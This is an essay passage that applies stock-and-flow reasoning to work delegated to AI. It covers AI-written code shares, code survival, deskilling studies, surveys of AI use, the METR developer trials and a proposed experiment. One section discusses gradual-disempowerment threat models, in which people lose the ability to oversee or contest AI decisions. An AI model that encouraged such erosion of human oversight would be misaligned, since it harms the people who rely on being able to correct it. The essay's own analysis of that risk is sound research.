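The argument against applying the experiments to real decisions is that real managers don't run a warehouse alone and from memory for 36 weeks. Accountants record what is on order, software proposes what to buy, and managers make the same decision again the next day. Some evidence suggests that such support works. Among the 492 firms whose accounts covered enough of both periods, Bray and Mendelson found that the average bullwhip effect was about a third smaller in 1995–2008 than in 1974–1994. They chose 1995 because the price of information technology began to fall much faster around then. But they can't show that computers caused the drop, and Cachon and colleagues' industry figures stayed mostly stable.

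Individual firms have gone further. From 2000, the machinery maker Caterpillar shared its sales data and forecasts with suppliers, and later promised not to change an order for three months after placing it. Excluding seasonal swings, the extra variability in its production fell from about 80% of the variance of its sales before 2000 to about 3% afterwards. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* also describes a project that removed the effect from a global supply chain for printer toner. None of this required managers to stop making the errors. A nervous manager may still want to double an order, but that matters little if the company has fixed its orders for three months.

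Software can also build in the error, so a firm that replaces a forgetful manager with a program could see its orders swing just as regularly. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* cites a proof about a common rule that orders enough to bring stock plus outstanding orders up to a target. If the software sets the target by projecting the latest trend forward indefinitely, the rule always amplifies swings in demand. If it assumes that the trend will fade, the rule amplifies them only for some patterns of demand.

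Talking with colleagues helps to some extent. In one experiment with the CO2 stabilization task, success rates rose markedly after people discussed it in groups, because the discussion exposed some of the faulty strategies. But in Wu and Katok's beer game, talking helped only teams whose members had also practised running the whole chain. People also ask for help only when they think they need it. Sterman asked 95 MIT graduate students to estimate how thick a sheet of paper would be after 42 folds and to give a range they were 95% sure contained the answer. The median estimate was 5 centimetres. The answer is about 440,000 kilometres, more than the distance to the moon, and none of the 95 ranges included it.

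The case that these errors also occur outside the laboratory is strongest where results come slowly. *Misspecified Beliefs about Time Lags* (2020) gives the example of a manager deciding how much to spend on research, which may pay off years later or never. The paper cites work by Nelson Repenning, Hazhir Rahmandad and Sterman, who argue that people learn slowly because they misjudge how long the delay is, not only because of the delay itself, and so credit or blame the wrong decision. For example, a plant manager who moves staff from maintenance to production gets more output at once. The machines wear out over the following years, output falls, and the obvious response is to move still more people to production.

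Someone managing a slow system may also leave before the results arrive. In the made-up fishery described earlier, the oversized fleet made its full catch for eleven years before the fish ran short. A minister who held office for any four of those years would have seen nothing wrong in the landings. Practice doesn't solve this either. Fu and Gonzalez's players needed several games, with a clear score each time, to halve their costs. A manager who must wait ten years to see how an investment turns out gets about four results in a forty-year career, each under different conditions and mixed with the effects of other people's decisions.

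So the argument that people don't make these errors outside the laboratory fits stocks such as groceries, spare parts and cash, which somebody counts and where delays are short and decisions are frequent. People are more likely to make the errors in systems with delays of years, such as factory capacity, maintenance, fish stocks and CO2.

Slow systems often have specialists with good models, such as biologists who estimate fish populations and climate scientists who calculate carbon budgets, so decisions may not rest on anyone's intuition about a stock. But a minister or a voter still has to act on the model while the catch looks healthy or the weather seems normal. At the Paris conference, people who worked on climate policy had the models' forecasts and still gave more weight to what they had believed before.

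## AI delegation described as a stock with flows and delays

People seem most likely to misjudge a stock when delays last for years and nobody counts what has built up. Work handed to AI systems may be such a case. The *delegated stock* is the total of tasks, decisions or products that depend on AI at a given moment. Its inflow is the work people hand over, and its outflow is the work they take back. An insurer that hands AI five more types of claim in a year and takes one back adds four to its delegated stock. The insurer may also have a supply line, such as software it has bought but won't install until next year.

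Computer code is the easiest example to study because companies publish how much of it AI writes, and researchers can follow individual lines in public projects.

### What the published figures measure

AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and 50% by fall 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), put the figure at 75% in *Cloud Next ‘26* and said that engineers approve the code. All three figures are shares of a flow, the code Google was adding at the time, so nobody can work out from them how much of Google's whole codebase AI wrote.

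Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a figure of the same kind. As of May 2026, the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. (To merge code is to add an approved change to the shared copy.)

Outside estimates also measure flows. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in public GitHub projects, and estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of the Python functions from contributors in the United States by December 2024. Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated on average that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025 (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026).

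People can easily drop the word "new" when they repeat these figures. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* describes the earlier figure as AI having generated around 25% of "Google's code". *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in September 2025 that "70, 80, 90 percent of the code is written by Claude". A reader could take either statement to mean the share of all existing code without making any error about accumulation.

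Google has not replaced the 75% with a newer share. According to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*, Pichai called the number "like meaningless" in October 2026 because AI now influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch. He said instead that in the four weeks after Google launched its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, engineers submitted 30% more code changes and reversed about a third fewer.

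These numbers are closer to an inflow and an outflow. If engineers had been submitting 1,000 changes a week and reversing 30, the net gain would have risen from 970 to about 1,280. But the submissions include work by both people and AI, and a reversal restores an earlier version that AI may also have written. Mint adds that the figures do not show how much of the improvement came from AI.

### A worked example

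Suppose a company's codebase holds 100 units of code, all written by people, and gains 20 units a year. AI writes 25% of the additions in the first year, 50% in the second and 75% in the third. The company then reconsiders and cuts AI's share to 50% and then 25%. The last column shows a second company that also rewrites a fifth of its existing code each year, using AI for the same share of the rewriting as of the additions.

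| Year | AI's share of additions | AI-written units | All units | AI's share of the whole | Share of the whole, with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5 | 120 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 15 | 140 | 10.7% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 75% | 30 | 160 | 18.8% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 40 | 180 | 22.2% | 41.1% |
| 5 | 25% | 45 | 200 | 22.5% | 36.6% |

In year 3 AI writes three-quarters of the additions but has written less than a fifth of the whole. In year 4 its share of the additions falls by a third, and its share of the whole still rises. Each year the share of the whole moves part of the way towards the share of the additions:

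$$s_t = s_{t-1} + \frac{a_t}{T_t}\,(p_t - s_{t-1})$$

Here $s_t$ is AI's share of the whole, $p_t$ is AI's share of the year's additions, $a_t$ is the amount added and $T_t$ is the new total. AI's share of the whole therefore rises as long as $p_t$ is above it, even if $p_t$ is falling. Someone using the correlation heuristic would expect AI's share of the whole to peak in year 3.

In this example, confusing the flow with the stock can lead to errors in either direction. A reader who mistakes 75% for AI's share of all the code in year 3 overestimates that share fourfold. A reader who hears in year 5 that AI's share of new code has dropped by two-thirds may think that reliance on AI has dropped too, although the amount of AI-written code is at its highest.

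A share also differs from a stock in that it can fall when nothing leaves. If AI wrote none of the additions in year 6, its 45 units would remain but would make up 20.5% of a larger total.

Rewriting old code shortens the lag. In the last column the share of the whole reaches 41% and then falls in year 5, because the company replaces so much of its code that the new mix soon shows up in the total. Fast growth also shortens the lag. At Anthropic, each engineer merged a constant number of lines of code per day from 2021 to 2024, and by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much. At that pace, a team of constant size would merge as much code in six months as it had in those four years. If AI wrote 80% of the new code, it would have written 40% of the total after those six months, leaving out the transition in 2025.

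HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports Anthropic's caution that lines of code are an imperfect measure and almost certainly overstate productivity gains. That matters less here because the question is how much code has accumulated. But some merged lines replace older ones, so the real share could differ a good deal from 40%.

### How quickly people replace AI-written code

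AI-written code leaves the stock when people delete it or replace it with their own. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 accepted pull requests (batches of changes proposed by a person or an AI agent) in 215 open-source projects. They followed each line until someone modified it or until the end of 2025, which allowed at least five months of follow-up for every line.

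With each pull request weighted equally, 34.5% of the lines in human pull requests changed in that time. The figure was 24.1% for AI tools that a developer supervises, mainly Copilot and Codex, and 38.0% for Devin, which its maker offers as an autonomous software engineer. These figures don't support the worry that projects accept AI code and soon throw it away. They also suggest that new code turns over quickly, although even a one-character edit counted as a change.

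A modified line stays in the delegated stock if an AI made the change, so not every modification returns code to a person. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), by the same researchers, found under each of its counting methods that people made most of the modifications to agents' code. When an agent modified the code, it was almost always the agent that had written it. Calculating the net flow would also require counting the human-written lines that agents replaced.

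The comparison of speeds is less certain. Rahman and colleagues ran 88 defensible versions of the analysis, and in nearly all of them code from supervised tools lasted longer than human code or about as long. Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when the researchers treated every line as independent, but in only 3 when they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together. Other teams have reported that human lines last longer than agents' lines, or that the two last about equally long. The outflow is therefore hard to estimate even for public code, where researchers can see every line and change.

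### Skill as a delayed second stock

Taking work back also requires people who can still do it. Human skill is a stock too, which practice builds up and time wears down. Suppose skill starts at 1, loses 20% of its level each year, and regains 20% times the share of work that people still do by hand:

$$H_{t+1} = H_t - 0.2\,H_t + 0.2\,m_t$$

$H_t$ is skill and $m_t$ is the share of work done by hand. If people do everything themselves, the loss and the gain are both 0.2, and skill stays at 1. If they permanently hand over half the work, skill gradually falls towards 0.5. The table compares this case with one in which the delegated share rises and falls as in the code example.

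| End of year | Skill, half the work delegated | Delegated share in the second case | Skill in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 25% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 50% | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 75% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 25% | 0.70 |

A manager who delegates half the work and checks the effect after a year would find skill at 0.9, after only a fifth of the eventual loss, and might conclude that the change was nearly harmless. In the second case, skill keeps falling in year 4 even though people have started taking work back. A reinforcing loop could make this worse, since people who have lost skill find it harder to take work back and may delegate more instead.

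The rates in this model are invented, and studies of skill so far support the direction of the change it predicts better than the speed. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced AI to help spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after it.

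That is a relative drop of about a fifth in a few months, whereas in the model a drop that size takes two years with half the work delegated. The doctors may have become less watchful without the AI's prompts rather than less skilled, and that could reverse sooner. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors to AI at random, so other changes at the centres could explain some of the drop.

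*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers, mostly junior, completed tasks with a Python library they didn't know, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The experiment measures the inflow of skill, since the participants had no skill with the library to lose. It also suggests that the model's estimate of skill is too low, because the model assumes that people learn nothing from work they do with AI. If such work taught them three-quarters as much as doing it by hand, roughly the ratio of the two scores, skill would settle at about 0.87 instead of 0.5. One short session can't establish that ratio, and programmers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who let it write the code.

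Skill may also fall before anyone delegates work to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that firms and workers have less reason to invest in training once they expect AI to take over a task, and calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who decides not to train as a translator because she expects AI to do the work reduces the future stock of translators, even if no current translator has delegated anything.

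### Would people notice a gradual loss of influence?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need human labour and cooperation. If AI gradually replaces people in all three, people could permanently lose their influence over them, even without a sudden takeover.

They ask whether people would notice this and stop it, and answer "Not necessarily", because pressures in one system spread to the others. For instance, a company that profits from replacing its staff can spend some of the profit on lobbying for laws that make replacement easier. This explains why people might fail to stop a change, but they could fail this way even if they had seen it coming.

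Later in the paper, Kulveit and colleagues write that economic growth could mask the shift. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 300 while the share that people direct falls from 90% to 50%. The amount they direct still grows from 90 to 150, so most people could be better off every year while their relative influence shrinks. They also write that it is hard to see how much societies depend on human participation because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Both arguments are plausible, but the first relies on people watching the wrong quantity and the second on their having nothing to compare the present with, rather than on people misjudging accumulation.

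As a remedy, they propose measuring more, for example AI's share of gross domestic product and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. Most such measures would again be shares of a flow, because output and decisions are both counted per period. They would help in judging who is steering the economy now, but finding out whether people could still do the work if they wanted it back would require a measure of skill.

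Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, makes a stronger claim about noticing. Sahoo argues that officials would eventually be unable to challenge AI's decisions, and that this outcome "would be invisible because it would be gradual". *Policy myopia* is the tendency of governments to deal with visible crises and neglect slower risks. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that amplify whatever grabs attention would push governments to react faster. Governments would then come to see human deliberation as a harmful delay and hand more decisions to AI, and officials who no longer deliberate would lose the ability to do so.

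He supports the argument with a model of $C_t$, the capacity of human institutions to contest AI's recommendations:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha U_t)$$

$D_t$ is the share of decisions delegated to AI, and $U_t$ is 1 if people leave their capacity unused that year and 0 otherwise. In the main version $\delta$ is 0.08 and $\alpha$ is 0.09. Sahoo reports that capacity falls below a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. With slower rates of loss this takes 40 to 50 years, and with faster ones 8 to 12. He concludes that such a point exists regardless of the numbers chosen.

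Sahoo's equation leads to this conclusion because it has no term that could make capacity grow. If institutions permanently delegate half their decisions but keep using their capacity, they lose 4% of it a year, so it halves in 17 years and keeps falling towards zero. The skill model above includes practice and settles at 0.5 instead. Sahoo's equation assumes that people don't regain capacity by using it, but we would need to find out whether they do.

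The evidence behind the rates is also weak. To support $\alpha$, Sahoo cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, whose title contradicts the kind of decay he wants to show. He also tests the model against the US budget and reports that spending on prevention was $150 billion in 2007, or about 86% of federal spending. Federal spending that year was about $2.7 trillion, so $150 billion was closer to 5%.

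Sahoo's main mechanism would work even if everyone understood the situation. He writes that an institution may know that preventing a disaster matters more than managing a visible crisis, and still fund crisis management because the crisis attracts attention. If he is right, teaching officials about stocks and flows would change little.

### Experiments on gradual change

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people hundreds of dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue or purple. When the researchers made blue dots rarer without telling them, people began to call some purple dots blue. This happened even when the researchers warned them about it or paid them to resist it. People also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare.

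The opposite case matters more for delegation. When the researchers made blue dots more common, people became stricter about what they called blue. Similarly, as AI becomes common at work, an employee who once counted a suggested sentence as AI's work might later count only whole documents, and so underestimate how much more AI now does. But the researchers asked people only to classify single items, not to keep a running total or report whether the mix was changing, so the study can't show how well people would track a stock.

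In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States. People remarked on unusual temperatures less often once they had experienced them for a few years. Their idea of normal weather seemed to be based on the weather roughly two to eight years earlier. Extreme temperatures still made their posts more negative, so people were apparently mentioning the weather less without having got used to it.

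A baseline that moves like this would hide much of a slow loss. In the skill model with half the work delegated, skill falls from 1 to 0.58 in eight years, but someone who compares year 8 with year 5 sees a drop of only 0.08. However, the study measured what people posted about, and they may notice more than they mention. Delegation may also be less gradual and more visible than a change in the climate. Nobody decides to change the weather, while a company that hands work to AI usually has to install a system, train its staff and perhaps lay some of them off. Google's share of AI-written code tripled in about 18 months, and the company announced the figures as it rose.

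### Where the analogy fails

All the water that leaves a tap enters the bathtub, but the work AI does is not all taken from people, because AI can do work that nobody did before. On Anthropic's figures, if the typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times what the engineer merged in 2024. If Claude writes 90%, the rest is 0.8 times as much. Engineers could therefore be writing about as much code by hand as before. The skill model predicts a large loss of skill here because it depends on the *share* of work that people do by hand, whereas a model based on the *amount* of practice would predict little or none.

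The units are also unclear. Rahman and colleagues checked 325 pull requests credited to AI agents in a widely used dataset. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, and the agent and a person had both made some in 22%. A person had made them all in 6%, and the rest were unclear. Pichai's remark that AI influences all the code Google touches uses an even vaguer unit.

Whether a figure describes a stock or a flow depends on what one counts. If the stock is all existing code, 75% is AI's share of the inflow. If the stock is the set of tasks that Google currently leaves to AI, including writing code, then 75% directly measures how far Google has delegated coding. Someone who wants to know who does the work today can use the figure without adding anything up.

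Some delegation is also easy to reverse. A company that lets AI answer its customers' emails can give the job back to its staff next week, if it still employs them and they remember how to do it. Delegated work resembles CO2, which stays in the air whatever people decide, only when taking the work back would be slow, for example because it involves millions of lines of code that nobody has read or a skill that takes years to rebuild. The time needed probably differs a lot between kinds of work, and a single "delegated stock" doesn't show that difference.

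The students in the department store task could see both flows, minute by minute, and still gave wrong answers. The public sees only AI's share of the inflow at a few companies, with no totals and hardly any information on the outflow. Even someone who reasoned perfectly could not work out the stock from that. If the public misjudges how much people have delegated, the cause could be missing information, so a wrong estimate alone would not be evidence of stock-flow failure.

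An experimenter could separate the two by giving people the missing numbers. The experiment could use the code example and state the size of the codebase, the yearly additions and AI's share of those additions. Participants would then be asked whether AI's share of the whole codebase rises or falls in year 4. Those who answer that it falls would be making the same error as the students who thought the store was fullest at minute 8.

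## What the public and leaders believe about how much is delegated to AI

Surveys, experiments and chat logs provide some direct evidence of what people believe about their reliance on AI, but far less than laboratory experiments provide on how people misjudge stocks, flows and delays. None of the researchers who collected the AI evidence set out to test whether people can work out a total from its inflow and outflow. They mostly asked how often people use AI, how much time it saves or whether it worries them, so a mistaken answer may have nothing to do with misjudging accumulation.

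People can hold separate beliefs about how capable AI is, how fast others are handing work to it, and how much already depends on it. Only the last concerns the delegated stock. An accountant might think that AI could do most of her firm's work and that her profession is adopting it quickly, yet know that her own firm delegates almost nothing to it.

Opinion polls on AI mostly measure how people feel about it or whether they think it is advancing too fast. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of 3,488 US adults were more worried than excited about the spread of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The question assumes that AI use is growing, so someone who thinks AI does little today could give the same answer as someone who thinks it already does a great deal. Nearly two-thirds of Americans also told Pew that AI is advancing too quickly, according to The Next Web's *Half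 of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), but a person could believe that without any idea of how much work AI does.

### What the public notices

Many people use AI without calling it AI. In *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, Maese reports a survey of nearly 4,000 US adults that Gallup ran in late 2024. Gallup defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence" and asked whether people had used an AI-enabled product in the past week. 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% weren't sure. Yet 99% had used at least one of six products that Gallup counts as AI-enabled, such as weather apps, streaming services and online shops, and 83% had used at least four.

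Gallup concludes that nearly two-thirds of Americans don't realise they use AI. That result depends partly on the definition of AI, since a person who understands weather forecasting could reasonably not think of a weather app as AI. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are more clearly AI, and 35% of the people who said they hadn't used AI had used one that week. Those people make up about one in six American adults. But all these figures measure whether people use certain products, and a person who opens a shopping site that recommends shoes hasn't necessarily let AI choose the shoes.

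People seem to notice AI more when it carries a label. Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install an app for this purpose, and found that around six in ten visited a search page with an AI summary in March 2025. In Morning Consult's August survey, *Americans Can’t Look Away From AI Summaries* (2025), 58% of US adults said they refer to such summaries. The close match is encouraging but may be partly coincidence, because visiting a page with a summary is not the same as relying on it, and the two samples were different people.

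Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 to estimate how often they interact with AI (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). Of these, 36% said several times a day or more, and 34% said less than several times a week. Pew also asked which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%. People who have chatbots in mind will leave out the software that their bank or employer uses to make decisions about them, and they could hardly count those decisions anyway. In Pew's *AI in Americans’ lives*, a majority said they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. This question comes closer to measuring the delegated stock than most poll questions do, because it concerns whether people could reverse the delegation, though it doesn't cover how large the delegation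 has become.

People sometimes overestimate how much others use AI. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), students at an elite college thought 65.2% of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork, when the true rate was 61.6%. Almost every group of students guessed too high. By contrast, 45.7% of the 647 participants in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) had used a chatbot in the previous two weeks to write or edit a message, yet people formed overly positive impressions of others from their written messages. Students talk about AI and watch each other use it, but the recipient of a well-written message sees only the text.

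### What leaders think their staff do

The most representative survey of executives covers a related question, how much firms and their executives use AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that around 70% of firms use AI. The executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter didn't use it at all, so many of them have little personal experience to help them guess how much is delegated.

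Executives and workers also disagree about how AI will affect employment. In a survey reported by Fortune (2026), executives predicted that it would cut employment by 0.7%, while employees predicted a rise of about 0.5% in their own firms over three years. The employees did not necessarily work for the same firms as the executives.

Direct comparisons of leaders' estimates with staff reports come from companies that sell advice or training, and they point in opposite directions. According to McKinsey's *Leaders underestimate employees’ AI use*, senior executives estimated that 4% of employees use generative AI for at least 30% of their daily work, whereas 13% of employees said they did. McKinsey is a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI. On the other side, Salivio (2026), in *UK leaders overestimate everyday use of AI at work*, reports a survey by Multiverse, which sells AI training,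 of 810 technology leaders and 1,190 employees in Britain and the United States:

| | Leaders who believed employees did this | Employees who said they did |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI as part of everyday work | 59% | 42% |
| Automate repetitive tasks | 60% | 36% |
| Analyse data to support decisions | 58% | 33% |
| Perform simple admin tasks | 52% | 37% |
| Hand whole tasks to AI (chief executives only) | 23% | 8% |

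The table doesn't show that leaders overestimate anything, because the left column is the share of leaders who hold a belief and the right column is the share of employees who do something. If 8% of a firm's staff hand whole tasks to AI, a chief executive who says that employees do this is correct, and one could as easily blame the 77% of leaders who don't say so for missing it.

Multiverse's employees also aren't typical of workers in general. Only 12% of more than 22,000 US workers told Gallup in the fall of 2025 that they used AI daily in their jobs (North State Journal, *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll*, 2026), compared with Multiverse's 42%.

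McKinsey's comparison is better because both sides answered about the same quantity, the share of employees whose AI use is above a threshold. But it still compares guesses with self-reports, and few people know whether they use a chatbot for 20% or 30% of their day. A firm that pays for its staff's AI accounts could check executives' guesses against its own logs. Those logs would cover only current use, so an executive could guess correctly without knowing whether the staff could still do the work themselves. None of these surveys covers ministers or civil servants.

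### Users compared with their own chat logs

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared people's beliefs about their AI use with their chat histories. The participants were 52 Americans who regularly asked ChatGPT or Claude about personal matters. Each participant chose and ranked the roles in which they used AI, then uploaded their chat history. Together, the histories contained about 140,000 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

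An AI model sorted the messages into eight roles. In four of them, which Cheng and colleagues call "oracle" use, the user hands over a judgement by asking the AI to interpret a situation, deliver a verdict, make a decision or write a message from scratch. The other four are milder counterparts, such as asking for options or for comments on a draft.

Only 12 of the 52 users correctly named the role AI played most often for them, though guessing among the eight roles would have produced only six or seven correct answers. The errors tended to understate delegation. Making decisions for the user was the most common role in the logs but ranked fourth in the self-reports, while helping the user weigh up a judgement ranked second to last in the logs but second in the self-reports.

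The share of oracle requests rose steadily over the period, and Cheng and colleagues suggest a "boiling frog" effect, in which people miss a change because it is gradual. The study doesn't test this, which would require checking whether people whose use rose slowly made larger errors than people whose use jumped. Participants may instead have preferred to describe themselves as thinking things through. They may also have described their recent habits rather than their whole history, but this would not explain the result, because the recent months had more oracle requests than the early ones.

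The logs come closer to measuring a stock than any of the surveys do, since each log is a total that built up message by message. But the number of past requests differs from the amount currently delegated. Someone who has asked an AI for 500 decisions can still make the next one herself, and the 500 matter only if they have changed what she is able or willing to do.

Participants then saw charts of their own use, and 35 of the 52 expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" When asked for one change they would make, 19 wanted to rely less on AI as an oracle. Of the 52, 25 thought their overall use was about right, 23 thought it was too high and 4 thought it was too low. Cheng and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't check whether anyone later changed their habits.

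Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found a similar gap on small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56. One group of participants said whether they preferred to do each task alone or with AI, and chose AI for 33% of the tasks. Another group did the tasks and used AI for 47%. On the easier versions, the shares were 20% and 38%. Stating a preference isn't quite the same as predicting one's behaviour, and because the groups contained different people, the result doesn't measure any individual's error.

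Another of their experiments found that using AI leads people to use it more. Participants told to use AI for two tasks then chose it for 44.5% of the tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% among those who had worked alone. This is a reinforcing loop, at least within a single session. Someone who forecast their own delegation without allowing for this loop would guess too low, even if they made no mistakes in adding it up.

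### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI made programmers faster. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI on.

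In one study, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

One participant says he kept important or daunting tasks out of the trial because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*). If developers had such tasks in mind when they looked back, part of the error in the 20% figure would come from thinking about work that METR didn't time. The forecasts don't have this problem, because developers made them for each task in the trial.

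The slowdown result is out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers were 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% did not submit some tasks. One participant finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier.

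Neither experiment measured how much work developers believed they had handed over to AI. Developers misjudged how AI affected their speed, which is a belief about AI's capability. The second experiment offers some evidence about the outflow from the stock of delegated work, meaning how readily people take work back. METR had run a trial in which developers did half their tasks without AI, but within about a year it was struggling to find enough people willing to do that. Their reluctance doesn't show that they couldn't work without AI, but a manager who assumes that staff will take work back whenever she asks may find that they resist.

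In a separate survey in early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer was 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. Repeating the previous year's growth rate would give about 3.1 times. The respondents may have underestimated exponential growth, or they may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The medians may not represent technical workers generally, because METR recruited partly through its contacts and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded.

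### Handing over personal judgements

People also hand over decisions in their private lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used privacy-preserving software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this *disempowerment potential* because transcripts rarely show what the user did next.

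The most common kind of severe case, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some of these, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged.

Even one severe case in a thousand conversations can add up. Someone who has five conversations a day has about 1,800 a year, so at that rate she would have nearly two severe ones. But the cases are probably not spread evenly, and most people may have none while a few have many. The study can't establish how they are spread because it examined single conversations and didn't follow people over time. It measures part of a flow, so it doesn't show how much any one person has come to depend on Claude.

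Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, in conversations on which users had sent feedback. They don't know why, but different kinds of users may have begun to send feedback. Users gave the moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. That could mean people don't notice a loss of independence while it is happening, and a few did later regret messages that Claude had drafted for them. It could also mean that many people want to be told what to do and are content with the result. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and outsiders can't check the conversations.

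### Explaining the gaps

Missing information can explain most of these errors. Weather apps rarely disclose that they use AI, executives don't watch their staff use it, and no chat program in these studies kept a tally for its users. People did better where AI use was visible, as in search summaries and among fellow students. Missing information would also be the easiest cause to fix, since a company could publish totals.

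Lack of interest is a less convincing general explanation, because half of Americans say they are more concerned than excited about AI. But a person can worry about AI and still not care whether a shopping site uses it. Motive probably matters more when users describe themselves, because it is more flattering to say you ask AI for perspectives than for orders. It could also matter for the companies behind the surveys of leaders, since a gap between leaders and staff helps sell consulting and training.

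Some people may have good reasons for paying little attention to how much they delegate to AI. A driver loses nothing by forgetting that her navigation app uses AI, and nearly half of Cheng and colleagues' participants still thought their use was about right after seeing the numbers. Calling these people mistaken would require evidence that the delegation harms them.

People who rely on the correlation heuristic will judge the total delegated to AI roughly correctly as long as hand-overs keep growing at a steady rate. Their error would show only once hand-overs slowed while the total kept climbing. Surveys from a period of rapid growth therefore can't confirm or rule out stock-flow failure, however good their samples are.

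### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experimenter can create the slowdown artificially. Suppose a council makes 400 kinds of decision, all of them by people at the start. Participants learn what happened over the next seven years:

| Year | Handed to AI | Taken back | Total resting on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 5 | 55 |
| 3 | 60 | 5 | 110 |
| 4 | 45 | 10 | 145 |
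| 5 | 30 | 10 | 165 |
| 6 | 15 | 10 | 170 |
| 7 | 5 | 20 | 155 |

A *flows group* sees only the columns for decisions handed over and taken back. A *totals group* sees only the last column. A *headline group* gets what the public usually gets, a single sentence saying that the council handed over 45 kinds of decision in year 4, down from 60 the year before. The experimenter assigns people to groups at random and asks everyone when AI handled the most kinds of decision, with "can't be determined" as an option. The experimenter also asks everyone whether the council should stop handing over more decisions.

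The right answer is year 6, though the headline group can't know that. People who assume that the total follows the hand-overs will choose year 3, and people who think that delegation never reverses will choose year 7. Half of each group would read the same numbers as a neutral story, such as books that a library moves to another branch and sometimes brings back. Each explanation then predicts a different result:

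| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| People lack the figures | The flows and totals groups both answer correctly, and only the headline group goes wrong |
| People misjudge accumulation | The flows group chooses year 3 and the totals group chooses year 6, in both stories |
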